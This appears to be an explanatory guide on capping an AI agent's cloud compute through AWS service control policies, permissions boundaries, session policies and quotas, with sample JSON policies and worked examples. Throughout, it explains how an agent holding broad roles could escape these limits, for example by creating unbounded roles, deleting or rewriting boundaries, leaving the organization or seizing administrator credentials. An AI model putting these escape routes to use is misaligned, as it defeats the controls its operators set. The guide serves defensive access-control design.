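# Cloud organization policies and service quotas as limits on an AI agent's compute use

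## What does it mean to put limits above an AI agent's cloud role?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud rent out computing capacity, mainly virtual machines and the specialised chips that train and run AI models, along with storage, databases and ready-made services. Customers order these by sending requests over the internet, which a program can do as easily as a person. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose steps towards a goal and then carries them out. To act in a company's cloud, it needs an identity there. On AWS that identity is normally a role. A role has its own permissions, and a person or program uses it through temporary credentials.

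The role's permissions are the first limit on the agent. Both providers also offer ceilings, which are limits that sit above the role. Someone other than the agent sets them. They grant no permissions, and they cap what the agent can do or consume however broad the role's own permissions are. For example, a company might restrict the agent's account to two of the provider's regions (the geographic areas where it runs data centres), or rely on a quota that stops the account at a fixed number of processors. Ceilings work only if the agent's role is subordinate, meaning that it has no authority over them and any increase has to come from a human administrator.

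Companies have a financial reason as well as a security one to put limits above an agent's cloud role. AWS chief executive Matt Garman said at the re:Invent conference in December 2026 that unpredictable costs often stop customers from ever deploying an agent, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*.

### How a cloud provider decides on a request

AWS uses a service called Identity and Access Management (IAM) to decide whether to carry out a request. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, each request includes a principal (the user, role or application making the request), an action, such as launching a virtual machine, and the resource to act on. It also includes context, such as the network address it came from, the time and the labels on the resource. IAM authenticates the principal, then finds the policies that apply and allows or denies the request.

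IAM denies an action unless some policy expressly allows it, and an express denial in any policy overrides every allowance elsewhere. Other policies can set a ceiling on what is allowed. A service control policy caps the permissions of all users and roles in the accounts beneath it, a permissions boundary caps those of a single user or role, and a session policy caps those of one set of temporary credentials. Where any of these exists, it must also allow the action. The general exception is the root user, the original sign-in that comes with every AWS account. IAM normally allows the root user's requests for resources in that account, but service control policies still limit the root user of an ordinary account in an organization.

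An agent's role might allow it to launch virtual machines anywhere in the world, while a service control policy on its account permits launches only in Frankfurt. The agent can then launch a machine in Frankfurt but not in Ohio. Adding permissions to the role doesn't change this, because the agent can do only what both the role and the policy allow.

IAM allows or denies each request separately and does not keep a running total of machines. If the policies allow an agent to launch one virtual machine of a certain type in Frankfurt, they will ordinarily allow the next thousand identical requests too, so limiting the number of machines requires something other than a permission.

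### Accounts and projects, and what sits over them

An AWS account is a container for resources, with its own users, roles and bills. A company with many accounts can gather them into an organization, which AWS describes as a tree. The root is at the top, organizational units (groups of accounts that can contain further groups) are below it, and the accounts are at the bottom. The tree can be up to five levels deep, counting the root and the lowest accounts. When an administrator attaches a policy to an organizational unit, the policy applies to every account inside it.

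One account in the tree, the management account, created the organization, pays for everything the other accounts use, and can attach or remove policies. All the other accounts are member accounts. The management account can name a member account as a delegated administrator for the organization, which lets people or programs with the right permissions in that account manage policies too. Service control policies do not restrict anyone in the management account, including an agent with a role there, which is why AWS advises customers to keep their resources out of it.

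Service control policies are also optional. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that they are unavailable to an organization that has enabled only consolidated billing, which combines its accounts' charges into a single invoice. A company can therefore run its agent in a member account of an AWS organization without any of these limits on the agent.

Google Cloud has a similar tree. Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* describes an organization at the top, optional folders below it, and then projects, which contain virtual machines and other resources. Rules that an administrator sets on the organization or a folder apply to everything under it. Unlike an AWS role, a Google Cloud role is a set of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal. The closest equivalent to an AWS role is a service account, an identity meant for a program.

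The two trees also pass permissions down differently. On AWS, an account has only the permissions that every level above it allows. Google's allow policies, which grant roles, add up, so a project's effective policy is the union of its own grants and those it inherits, according to Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control*. An agent's service account that received a broad role at the organization level therefore keeps it in every project, whatever the project's own allow policy contains. Anyone who wants to restrict the account from above needs either a deny policy or an organization policy, which limits how resources may be configured.

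Google Cloud's default permissions are worth checking before an agent gets access. By default, everyone in a new organization's domain can create projects and billing accounts, and whoever creates a project becomes its owner. An agent using an ordinary employee's credentials can therefore create its own project unless an administrator has removed that default. The new project inherits the organization's policies and has its own quota, because Google Cloud sets quotas per project, according to course material from the training company KodeKloud.

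### How an agent comes to hold a role

Where the agent runs largely determines whose permissions it has. AWS explains this in *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, an April 2026 guide by its solution architect Riggs Goodman III. Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to call outside tools, and an MCP server is the program that offers those tools.

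A coding assistant such as Claude Code or Amazon's Kiro runs on a developer's own machine. It gets its AWS credentials from the same places as the developer's other programs, typically a named profile in a configuration file. The developer chooses the assistant's role by choosing the profile.

A hosted agent runs on infrastructure that the cloud provider manages, such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. Whoever sets up the agent gives it an execution role, whose permissions cover everything the agent does. The agent's code can request narrower temporary credentials before each task by attaching a session policy. Goodman calls this the strongest form of enforcement because it tailors permissions to each tool use. It protects less well against the agent itself if the process that requests the narrow credentials also holds the broad ones. A cautious estimate of the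 agent's access would therefore include everything the execution role allows, along with any role it can assume.

AWS warns that, without controls from the organization, developers working on laptops often give agents their own administrator credentials, shared development roles or even production roles. Those roles were made for people. An administrator may have permission to delete any file in the company's storage because the company trusts that administrator to know which files matter. An agent with the same role can send thousands of requests in seconds without that judgment. AWS gives no figures for how often this happens, and it sells the remedies. But its maturity scale for managing agent identities is consistent with the warning. Organizations that reuse some roles across agents and human users are at the lowest level, and those that give each agent a dedicated role are higher.

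An AI agent that uses a person's cloud role can sometimes get around the limits above that role, depending on what the person is allowed to do. If the role belongs to a developer who administers one member account, the agent is still bound by the organization's service control policies, just as the developer is, but it may be able to rewrite permissions inside the account. If the role belongs to someone who manages the organization's policies, the agent can edit those policies, even if they were written correctly.

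Some features that AWS added for agents make it harder to say which role an agent has. Since June 2026, an agent using the AWS MCP Server has been able to name a different profile for each command, and so move between accounts and roles within one conversation. AWS (2026) presents this as a safeguard against commands reaching the wrong account, but it works only if the agent names the right profile. The most an agent could do therefore depends on the combined permissions of all the profiles it can use. A person can also authorize an agent by signing in through a browser, and AWS lets even an account's root user do this. AWS notes that the authorization gives the agent no additional AWS permissions, but the agent's permissions are modest only if those of the person signing in are.

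Newer products aim to give agents their own identities. At re:Invent in December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives an agent a cryptographically verifiable identity and means it need not work with an employee's permissions, according to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. A feature that AWS previewed at about the same time distinguishes between agents that share a role, though Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* lists only AgentCore and Amazon's Kubernetes service (a system for running software in containers) as supported. Identifying agents is harder on laptops. The AWS specialist Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration that marks in AWS's activity log whether a request came from an engineer or an agent on the engineer's machine. He describes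 the detection as best-effort and concedes that a malicious agent could avoid it. These identities make it easier to write a rule for agents alone, but the company still has to write it.

### Which actions, which configurations, how much

Goodman's first principle for agent permissions is to assume that an agent could use every permission it has. An ordinary program's code shows which requests it will make, but an agent's code shows only which tools it has, because the model chooses among them when it runs. The guide gives four ways for that choice to go wrong: the model misreads a request, an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent reads, the agent reasons its way to a bad conclusion, or someone has tampered with one of its tools. An administrator who designs for the worst use of the permissions does not need to predict which of these will occur.

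AWS recommends limits on roles and accounts in addition to controls on tools because an agent may be able to bypass the tools. AWS's own MCP servers label the requests that pass through them, and a policy can refuse requests with that label. But a coding assistant that can run shell commands may send the same request directly to AWS without the label, and the policy will not refuse it. Permissions boundaries and service control policies apply whether the request goes through an MCP server or directly to AWS.

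Goodman's examples mostly concern deleted or stolen data. Compute differs because permission to launch virtual machines has no natural limit, whereas an agent with permission to delete files can delete only the files that exist. It therefore helps to distinguish three things that a ceiling might restrict.

Permissions determine which actions a role may take, such as launching a virtual machine. Resource rules determine which configurations are allowed, such as whether a machine in a project may run in a given region or have a public network address. Google's organization policies are resource rules. AWS has a counterpart in its declarative policies, which enforce chosen settings for services such as EC2, its virtual machine service, and which apply even to the management account when an administrator attaches them to the root. Quotas and spending limits determine how much is allowed. A service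 quota is the provider's maximum on the amount of a resource in an account or project, while a spending limit stops or pauses resources once their cost reaches, or is forecast to reach, a set sum. These categories overlap somewhat, since a service control policy can include conditions about regions and so partly act as a resource rule.

| Ceiling | What it limits | Where it attaches | Who can change it |
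|---|---|---|---|
| Service control policy (AWS) | Actions open to all users and roles in member accounts | Root, organizational unit or member account | The management account, or a delegated administrator for the organization |
| Permissions boundary (AWS) | Actions that one user or role can gain from its own policies | A single user or role | Any principal in the account with permission to edit it, ideally only a security team |
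| Organization policy (Google Cloud) | Configurations of resources | Organization, folder or project | Holders of Google's Organization Policy Administrator role |
| Service quota (both) | Amount of a resource | Account or project, often per region | The provider, when a principal with the right permission asks |
| Spending limit (both, for some services) | Accumulated cost | Depends on the product | Administrators of the billing or of the service |

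Only the last two rows contain a number. If a company writes service control policies but never looks at its quotas, it has decided what kind of compute its agent may use and left the amount to the provider's defaults.

A set of limits should be judged by how much compute the agent could obtain if it used every permission it has, and by whether it could raise that amount. Suppose a company gives an agent a role for a nightly data job that needs four virtual processors. The role may launch machines in two regions, and the account's quota allows 100 virtual processors in each. The agent could therefore run 200 processors, fifty times what the job needs, until someone stops them. It could get more than 200 if the role also allows actions that have little to do with launching machines, such as requesting a larger quota, editing policies or creating other roles, or if the machine the agent runs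 on holds a profile for another account.

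## How do AWS service control policies limit every role in an account?

A service control policy (SCP) is a text file that AWS checks whenever any user or role in the accounts it covers makes a request. The same SCPs apply if an agent switches to a more powerful role in the same account or to a new role it creates there.

### How AWS combines policies from different levels

According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, an account can use an action only if an Allow statement in an SCP covers that action at the root, at every organizational unit (OU) on the path down to the account, and at the account itself. A Deny statement at any of those levels blocks the action, whatever the other levels allow.

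When a company turns on SCPs, its accounts keep their access because AWS attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess, which allows every action, to the root and to every OU and account. Administrators can add Deny statements alongside this policy or replace it with a narrower one. AWS requires at least one SCP at each level, but if an administrator removes FullAWSAccess and leaves only Deny statements, every member account below that level loses all access.

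When several SCPs are attached at the same level, their Allow statements add up. In one of AWS's examples, the root has two policies. One allows IAM and the virtual machine service EC2, and the other allows S3, which stores files, and CloudWatch, which monitors resources. The OUs below still have FullAWSAccess. Accounts in those OUs can use only those four services, because every level must allow a service before an account can use it.

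One formula covers all of this. Number the levels from 0 (the root) to n (the account), and treat each letter as a set of requests:

E = (P ∩ A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) ∖ (D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

- E is the set of requests that AWS will carry out for the role.
- P is the set of requests that the role's own policies grant.
- Aᵢ is the set of requests that at least one Allow statement at level i covers.
- Dᵢ is the set of requests that at least one Deny statement at level i covers.
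- The symbol ∩ keeps only what is in every set, ∪ combines sets, and ∖ removes the second set from the first.

E can't be larger than P, because SCPs don't grant permissions. A role with no permissions can do nothing even under FullAWSAccess. E also can't be larger than any of the A sets, so loosening the policy at one level has no effect if another level is tighter. In another AWS example, the root denies S3 and an OU allows only S3, so the account in that OU can't access any service.

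A company may also use other limits, such as a permissions boundary on the role or a resource control policy, which caps access to the organization's resources. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that each of these must also allow an action before the role can take it.

Some resources, such as storage buckets, have their own policies that grant access to them. Within a single account, such a grant can often make up for one missing from the role's policies, which in effect enlarges P. It cannot make up for an Allow missing from the SCPs. According to AWS (2025), the system first looks for a Deny in every applicable policy, then rejects the request if the SCPs lack an Allow, before it considers the grants in resource and role policies.

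### An administrator role asks for three machines

Suppose a company keeps its agent in an account directly under an OU called Agents. The root, the OU and the account all have FullAWSAccess. The agent's role has AdministratorAccess, a ready-made AWS policy that grants every action on every resource, so P contains every possible request. The company then attaches a second policy to the Agents OU, adapted here from examples in AWS's *SCP syntax*:

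```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlySmallMachines",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "ec2:InstanceType": ["t3.medium", "t3.large"]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyFrankfurt",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "NotAction": ["iam:*", "cloudfront:*", "route53:*", "support:*"],
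      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-central-1" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

AWS calls a virtual machine an instance, and the RunInstances action launches one. The first statement denies any launch unless the instance type is t3.medium or t3.large, two small general-purpose machines. The statement lists only the instance as its resource because the other resources involved in a launch, such as the disk image, disk and network connection, have no instance type to compare.

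The second statement denies every action outside Frankfurt (eu-central-1), except in the four services listed after NotAction, which handle identities, content delivery, domain names and customer support. These services are global, so a region rule without the exceptions could block ordinary use of them. AWS makes the same exceptions in its own example.

The agent first asks for a p5.48xlarge in Frankfurt, a machine with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. The role's own policies allow the request, and so does FullAWSAccess at all three levels. But the machine type isn't on the list, so the first statement denies the launch. Adding permissions to the role wouldn't help, because it already has all of them.

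The agent then asks for a t3.large in Ohio. The first statement doesn't apply because the type is acceptable, but the second denies the request because the region isn't Frankfurt. When the agent asks for a t3.large in Frankfurt, neither statement applies and AWS launches the machine.

Before a company could rely on this policy, it would first need to add a rule about machines that already exist. AWS has a separate action for modifying an instance, and Instruqt, a provider of online software labs, says in its documentation that limiting instance types requires a rule on that action as well as on launches. AWS describes a similar gap for disks in *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)*. A condition on disk type checks the type before the change, so an SCP that permits only one disk type can't prevent someone from converting an existing disk to another type. The simplest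 way to protect the limit on instance types is to deny the modify-instance action entirely, although this also blocks harmless changes.

The second addition is a rule that denies the action for leaving the organization, as one of AWS's example policies does. An account that leaves is no longer subject to the organization's SCPs, and a role with full administrator permissions may be able to take it out. An account that holds an agent with a broad role should therefore have this rule.

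A company may also want to exempt a human's emergency role in the account from the limits. SCPs don't support the Principal element, which names users and roles in some other AWS policies, but a condition can check the name of the role making the request. If the agent can use the exempt role or change who may use it, the agent can get around the limits. Another AWS example denies changes to a named administrator role across all affected accounts, and a company could use that rule to protect the exempt role.

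### When AWS adds a new machine or service

AWS regularly adds services and instance families, which are groups of related machine types. Whether an existing SCP blocks these additions depends on how its lists work.

An allow list limits the account to what is on the list. If a company replaces FullAWSAccess with a policy that allows only EC2 and CloudWatch, a service that AWS launches next month stays unavailable until someone adds it. Engineers call this failing closed, because an outdated list blocks too much. A deny list fails open, because it blocks only what it names and a new service is available until someone forbids it.

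*Unlock new possibilities*, a post on AWS's security blog, describes a policy that denied AI models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Meta by name and needed an update each time another unwanted model became available. AWS's improved version still uses a Deny statement but exempts only Amazon's own models, so it automatically blocks new models from other companies. The sample policy for the Agents OU treats instance types the same way.

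New hardware poses the same difficulty. At re:Invent in December 2026, AWS showed Trainium3SR, a system for running AI models that pairs its existing Trainium3 chip with a new processor, and offered it in a limited preview, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). If AWS later sells it as a new instance type, a policy that denies all types except two will block it, but a deny list last updated in November won't.

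A policy that allows only EC2 blocks new AWS services, but it does not block new GPU machines within EC2, because they fall under the same permission as the old ones. The table below shows what each kind of rule does when it is the only restriction.

| Rule | New instance family in EC2 | New compute service |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only listed services, including EC2 | Available | Blocked |
| Deny listed instance types | Available | Available |
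| Deny all instance types except those listed | Blocked | Available |
| Deny all services except those listed, including EC2 | Available | Blocked |

For an agent whose job is known in advance, it makes sense to deny all services except those on one list and all instance types except those on another. Wildcards weaken these lists because they also match items added later. For example, an exception for "t3.*", which matches every type beginning with "t3.", would cover any size that AWS later adds to that family. AWS warns that wildcards in action names will likewise match new actions.

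Launch rules that fail closed can also interfere with managed services that launch virtual machines for the customer. AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, describes this problem for three such services and suggests a policy that allows launches from their disk images. AWS warns that users can then launch machines manually from the same images. An agent could therefore use such an exception to launch machines, although a separate rule on instance types would still apply to those machines.

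Another weakness of Allow statements is that they add up within a level, so a broad one cancels the limit set by a narrow one beside it. If an administrator attaches a short allow list to an OU but forgets to remove FullAWSAccess from the OU, the list has no effect, possibly without an error. A Deny statement works whatever else is attached. AWS therefore recommends one broad Allow with several specific Denies in most cases. This setup can still fail closed if the Deny statements name what is permitted and deny everything else.

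### Who can change an SCP

A role in a member account, even one with AdministratorAccess, cannot create, edit, attach or remove SCPs unless the management account has delegated that work to the member account. A role in the management account needs the relevant IAM permissions to do this.

The management account delegates control of SCPs through a delegation policy, which names a member account, the actions that account may perform and the policies, OUs or accounts it may perform them on. AWS also requires an administrator to grant matching IAM permissions to particular users or roles in the member account, so delegation doesn't give every role there power over SCPs. However, an agent with full administrator permissions in that account would already have those IAM permissions.

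The management account can delegate editing SCPs and attaching them separately. One of AWS's sample delegations lets a member account create, update and delete SCPs but not attach or detach them. The delegated account can also edit policies that the management account created, so it could loosen an SCP that already applies to the agent without detaching anything. A delegation can limit attaching and detaching to one OU or one account. AWS notes that permission for an OU doesn't extend to the OUs inside it or to their accounts.

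An organization can delegate many actions in AWS, including turning off an entire policy type, but it can't delegate moving an account to a different OU or rewriting the delegation itself. A delegated administrator therefore can't use this mechanism to move the agent's account out of an SCP's scope or to widen its own authority.

Since June 30, 2026, AWS has rejected new or updated delegations that use NotAction or NotResource, the elements that mean "everything except". These elements could give a member account unintended access to actions for managing the organization. Older delegations with these elements still work, so a company that set up delegation before the change needs to review its delegations.

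*2.1.5 Ensure delegated admin manages AWS Organizations policies*, a check from the security company Tenable, recommends managing organization policies from a dedicated member account instead of the management account. Fewer people and programs then need access to the management account, which SCPs don't restrict. However, delegation adds a second account from which someone could loosen the agent's limits, so the agent should have no role in either account.

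Anyone with permission to disable the SCP policy type can also detach every SCP from the organization's root, OUs and accounts at once. Enabling the type again restores only FullAWSAccess, so an administrator has to reattach the other policies by hand. Until then, an agent with AdministratorAccess can use every permission its role grants. A company should therefore keep its own record of where each policy is attached, and restrict the permission to disable the policy type as tightly as the permission to edit SCPs.

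Ordinary editing mistakes can loosen a limit too. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can compare two versions of a policy and determine whether the new one permits more than the old one. A company can run this check automatically before a change takes effect. It can also attach a new policy to a test OU and move accounts into that OU a few at a time. AWS strongly recommends testing a policy this way before attaching it to the root.

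### The management account and the root users

AWS states that SCPs don't restrict the management account but gives no reason. The exemption is probably meant to prevent a lockout. If someone removed the last Allow statement at the root, every member account would lose access to AWS, and someone would still need to be able to restore the statement. An SCP on the management account would also be a weak limit, because anyone there who manages policies could remove it.

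SCPs apply to all member accounts, including delegated administrators, and to their root users. A root user has full access without any policy granting it, so administrators inside the account can't restrict that access by removing permissions, as they could for a role. An SCP can restrict it because it sets the maximum permissions for the whole account. In the formula, a root user's P contains everything, like that of the administrator role in the example.

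A few tasks are exempt from SCPs. For example, a member account's root user can still sign up for AWS's Enterprise support plan or set up certain records for email servers. None of the root user's exempt tasks launches a machine. SCPs also don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act in an account.

SCPs cover only users and roles that belong to the organization's own accounts. If the agent obtains credentials for a role in an outside company's account, the SCPs on its usual account don't limit what it does with them. AWS defines SCPs as limits on users and roles, so they may not cover the separate identities that IAM for Agents provides. A company that adopts the service should test a forbidden launch under one of these identities before relying on an SCP to stop it.

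### More room and a fuller language

In September 2025, AWS (2025) extended the SCP language to match that of ordinary IAM policies, without requiring changes to existing SCPs. Allow statements can now include conditions, name individual resources and use NotAction. Wildcards can now appear at the start or in the middle of an action's name, not only alone or at the end. SCPs can also use NotResource, which the improved policy for AI models uses to block all models except Amazon's.

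AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what Allow statements in a service control policy can do. The table in *SCP syntax* includes the features announced in 2025, but a later passage still requires Allow statements to cover all resources. The announcement and the security blog post both match the table, so an administrator can write an allow list that applies only in certain regions. AWS still prefers Deny statements for most purposes.

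In May 2026 AWS also doubled the number of SCPs that administrators can attach to each root, OU or account, from 5 to 10, and the maximum length of each policy, from 5,120 to 10,240 characters (AWS, 2026). Each level can therefore hold 102,400 characters of policy, four times the previous 25,600. The increase applied automatically to all organizations. Policies that an account inherits don't count towards its 10, but a company can't ask AWS to raise that maximum.

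The extra space is most useful to companies with complicated organizations or long deny lists. A short policy is enough for an agent that needs two types of machine in one region, as the example shows. AWS also attaches some SCPs itself in certain setups, including a rule on regions that applies to all users in what it calls a project.

### An SCP can forbid a type of machine but cannot count machines

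An SCP can't limit how many machines an agent runs. Its conditions can check a request's region or instance type against a list, but AWS evaluates each request separately, so a policy can't allow the first ten launches and refuse the eleventh.

The agent in the example can't launch the GPU machine, which has 192 virtual processors, but it can launch as many t3.large machines in Frankfurt as other limits permit. Each t3.large has two virtual processors, so 96 of them match the GPU machine's total. They have no GPUs, so they are a poor substitute for training a large AI model. For work that divides easily among ordinary processors, such as processing many files, the SCP barely limits how much the agent can do.

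An SCP can still reduce the total indirectly, because many AWS quotas apply to each region separately. The agent with the nightly data job could run 200 virtual processors, 100 in each of two regions, so an SCP that blocked one region would cut the total to 100. The quota sets that remaining limit, and if AWS raised it to 1,000, the same SCP would allow ten times as much compute.

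## How does a permissions boundary limit an agent that can create roles?

An agent that deploys software often needs to create roles, because the software itself has to make requests to AWS. For example, a virtual machine needs a role to send its logs to CloudWatch, as does a program on Lambda, AWS's service for running code without managing a server. AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* explains that central security teams used to create all these roles, which became a bottleneck as companies moved more applications to the cloud. Letting developers or agents create the roles themselves avoids the wait, but it may also let them get around their own limits.

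Suppose an agent's role allows it to create and use other roles but not to launch virtual machines. The agent could create a role with every permission and switch to it. AWS would then check the new role's policies instead of the old role's, as AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains. The agent could now launch any machine that the account's SCPs and quotas allow.

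### How a boundary works on one role

A permissions boundary is a policy that limits what a user or role can be granted by its identity-based policies, which are the ones attached directly to it. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user whose boundary allows S3, CloudWatch and EC2, and whose only other policy allows her to create users. She can't do anything in AWS, because the boundary doesn't allow creating users and no policy grants her the three services it allows.

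The formula for SCPs needs one more set to include the boundary:

E = (P ∩ B ∩ A) ∖ D

As before, P is the set of requests that the role's own policies grant, and E is the set that AWS will carry out. B is the set that the boundary allows, A is the set that the SCPs allow at every level, and D is the set that any of these policies explicitly denies. Adding permissions to the role enlarges P but not B.

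AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, part of its guidance on designing agents, recommends a boundary on every agent role. It rates the risk as high if agents' permissions aren't limited in this and related ways. A boundary still limits a role if someone widens the role's policies. But a role that the agent creates starts without a boundary unless a rule requires one, so the boundary on the agent's own role must also control how the agent creates other roles.

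### AWS's example, with an agent as the delegate

AWS shows how to write such rules with an example in which María, who administers a company's account, wants her colleague Zhang to create users for her. An agent could do Zhang's job. The example is about users, but IAM has matching actions for roles.

María writes three policies:

- XCompanyBoundaries is the boundary for every user the agent creates. It allows everything in S3, CloudWatch, EC2 and DynamoDB, a database service, and lets users manage their own passwords and access keys. It denies access to a bucket of logs and to one production machine.
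- DelegatedUserBoundary is the agent's own boundary. It lets the agent create users and change their permissions only if those users have XCompanyBoundaries as their boundary. It also allows everything in CloudWatch and various other identity tasks, such as resetting passwords, for anyone except María. It denies removing any user's boundary or editing either boundary policy.
- DelegatedUserPermissions grants the agent every IAM action, five actions for reading CloudWatch data, and permission to list the files in one bucket.

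The agent can do only what the last two policies both allow. Its permissions policy grants full IAM access, but its boundary limits that access to the tasks María listed. The boundary allows everything in CloudWatch, so the agent can use all five CloudWatch actions in its permissions policy. The agent can't list the files in the bucket because its boundary doesn't allow any S3 action.

María asks the agent to create a user for a new colleague, Nikhil. The agent gives him full IAM access and read-only access to S3 but leaves out the boundary, as Zhang does in AWS's version of the example, and AWS refuses the request. When the agent adds XCompanyBoundaries, AWS creates the user. Although Nikhil's permissions include full IAM access, the boundary lets him change his own password but not create users or edit his own policies.

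Nikhil can read files in S3 although the agent can't, and AWS points out that María is in effect trusting her delegate with S3. She is also trusting it with compute, because the agent could grant EC2 permissions it lacks to a user it creates, then create an access key for that user. XCompanyBoundaries allows every type of machine, including those with GPUs. To find out what compute the agent could obtain, an administrator should therefore check the boundary on the identities it creates as well as the agent's own permissions. Limits on instance types and regions belong in that boundary too.

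Like an SCP, a permissions boundary can't cap an agent's total compute use. An agent that creates twenty roles under the same boundary could launch machines from all of them until it reaches the account's quota.

### The four conditions that make delegation safe

María's arrangement depends on four conditions.

A permissions boundary limits an agent that can create roles only if every identity the agent creates must also have the boundary. Without this rule, the agent can create an unrestricted role and switch to it. AWS's sample policy for developers allows role creation if the new role has the boundary. But IAM combines Allow statements, so this condition has no effect if another of the developer's policies allows role creation without it. María avoids this by putting the condition in the agent's own boundary, which still applies if another policy grants the agent full IAM access.

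AWS re:Post's *How to guide AI agents to use your IAM permission boundaries* uses a Deny statement instead, which also avoids the problem. A shortened version for an agent might read:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "iam:CreateRole",
    "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
    "iam:PutRolePolicy",
    "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
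      "iam:PermissionsBoundary": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentRoleBoundary"
    }
  }
}
```

This rule prevents the agent from creating a role without the boundary, adding permissions to a role that lacks the boundary, or replacing the boundary with a looser one. If the agent can also create users, the rule needs to cover them too.

Nobody under the scheme may remove the boundary. A role with AdministratorAccess and a tight boundary can do little, but AWS's *DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary* warns that deleting the boundary might let anyone who uses the role perform every action its policies grant. María denies all users permission to delete it. The re:Post sample blocks replacing the boundary with another policy but doesn't block deleting it, so a company that copies the sample should also deny deletion.

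The agent must not be able to edit the boundary policy. AWS keeps several versions of a policy and applies the one marked as the default. If the agent could add a permissive version and make it the default, it would loosen the limits on every role with that boundary at once. María therefore denies the agent permission to create or delete versions of either boundary policy, change its default version, or delete the policy itself.

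The agent must also be unable to alter or take over identities that lack the boundary. Many accounts already have administrators without one, and an agent that can reset an administrator's password can gain that access without creating a role. AWS's example is weak because it protects only María's user. Zhang could create an access key for any other user, including a second administrator. It would be safer to let the agent manage only identities whose names begin with a set prefix, and to ensure they all have the boundary.

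Deployment tools can create powerful roles too. The AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which sets up cloud resources from code, creates a deployment role with AdministratorAccess by default, according to AWS. An agent that deploys through the CDK may be able to act through that role, so the company should narrow the role's permissions before allowing this.

The boundary requirement can also interfere with an agent's legitimate work. According to AWS re:Post, most public code samples leave out the boundary, so coding agents trained on them often write code that AWS rejects. Some tools, including the CDK, also create roles that the agent's code never mentions. AWS re:Post suggests giving the agent a file of instructions for adding the boundary in each tool. The file saves debugging time, but the IAM policy enforces the limit whether or not the agent follows the instructions. If deployments still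 fail, the company should find out why before granting more permissions. AWS's guidance on agents lists granting permissions after access errors without review as a common mistake.

### Which grants can bypass a boundary

AWS denies a request explicitly when a Deny statement covers it, and implicitly when nothing allows it. A resource-based policy, such as the one on a storage bucket or a stored password, sometimes overrides an implicit denial in a boundary but never an explicit one.

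The outcome depends on whom the resource-based policy names. When an agent starts using a role, AWS creates a session with its own name, and a policy can grant access to the role or to that one session. AWS gives these rules for access within a single account:

| The resource-based policy grants access to | Does an implicit denial in the boundary block it? |
|---|---|
| A role | Yes |
| One session of a role | No |
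| A user | No |
| Everyone, with a condition that names the role | No |

In AWS's example, Nikhil's boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords and keys. A policy attached to a secret can still let him read it, because the boundary denies that access only implicitly. He can't write to the logs bucket even if a policy on the bucket allows it, because the boundary explicitly denies him access to that bucket.

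These exceptions expose data more often than compute. AWS says only a few kinds of resource support such policies, and gives storage buckets and two messaging services as examples. However, a stored secret could contain credentials for another account that has its own compute. The agent usually can't create an exception itself unless its boundary lets it edit the resource's policy. It is more likely that a colleague grants access without knowing about the boundary.

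Because of this weakness, which SCPs don't have, administrators should use a boundary's Allow statements to cover the agent's job and add Deny statements for anything it must never do. For compute, this means denying unapproved instance types and regions, as the SCP for the Agents OU does.

Boundaries can also block access that a company meant to give. Some resource-based policies deny everyone except the principals listed in the NotPrincipal element. AWS warns that such a denial always applies to users and roles with a boundary, even if they are listed, and recommends using a condition on the principal's name instead.

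### How a session policy differs

A session policy narrows a role's permissions for one set of temporary credentials. In one of AWS's examples, a role can list, read, write and delete files in a bucket. A session policy that leaves out deletion produces credentials that can only list, read and write those files.

AWS recommends a permissions boundary for an agent's broad limits and session policies for individual operations, with sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. The boundary applies to every session of its role, even if the agent requests credentials without a session policy. A session policy doesn't carry over to another role, so if the policy allows the agent to create and use a new role, AWS evaluates requests under that role without the old session policy.

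Companies that use a ready-made coding assistant can't make it attach session policies, so AWS advises them to rely on boundaries and SCPs. If the assistant shares a role with a developer, a boundary on that role also restricts the developer, which is another reason to give the assistant its own role. AWS also suggests labelling agent roles so that a security team can find any that lack a boundary.

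AWS uses session policies in its own DevOps Agent, which investigates operational problems and has been able to make changes since August 2026. Takayama (2026) tested the new feature in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The default role's permissions cover almost everything except services that manage identities, credentials and accounts. But a human has to approve each change, and the credentials for that change allow only the approved operation on the approved resources. These credentials can include only actions on a list that AWS maintains.

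In Takayama's first test, the agent proposed changing a firewall rule. The role allowed this, but the action wasn't on AWS's list and the agent couldn't carry it out. In the second test, the agent added a missing network route after Takayama approved the change.

According to the AWS documentation that Takayama quotes, the agent also refuses to change permissions boundaries or to pass a role to a service, even if its role allows this and a human approves. Passing a role means assigning it to something like a virtual machine, whose software can then use the role's permissions. Takayama didn't test these refusals. Given these refusals, it may be simpler for many companies to create the few roles an agent needs in advance and not let it create any.

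### Fixed boundaries in temporary delegation

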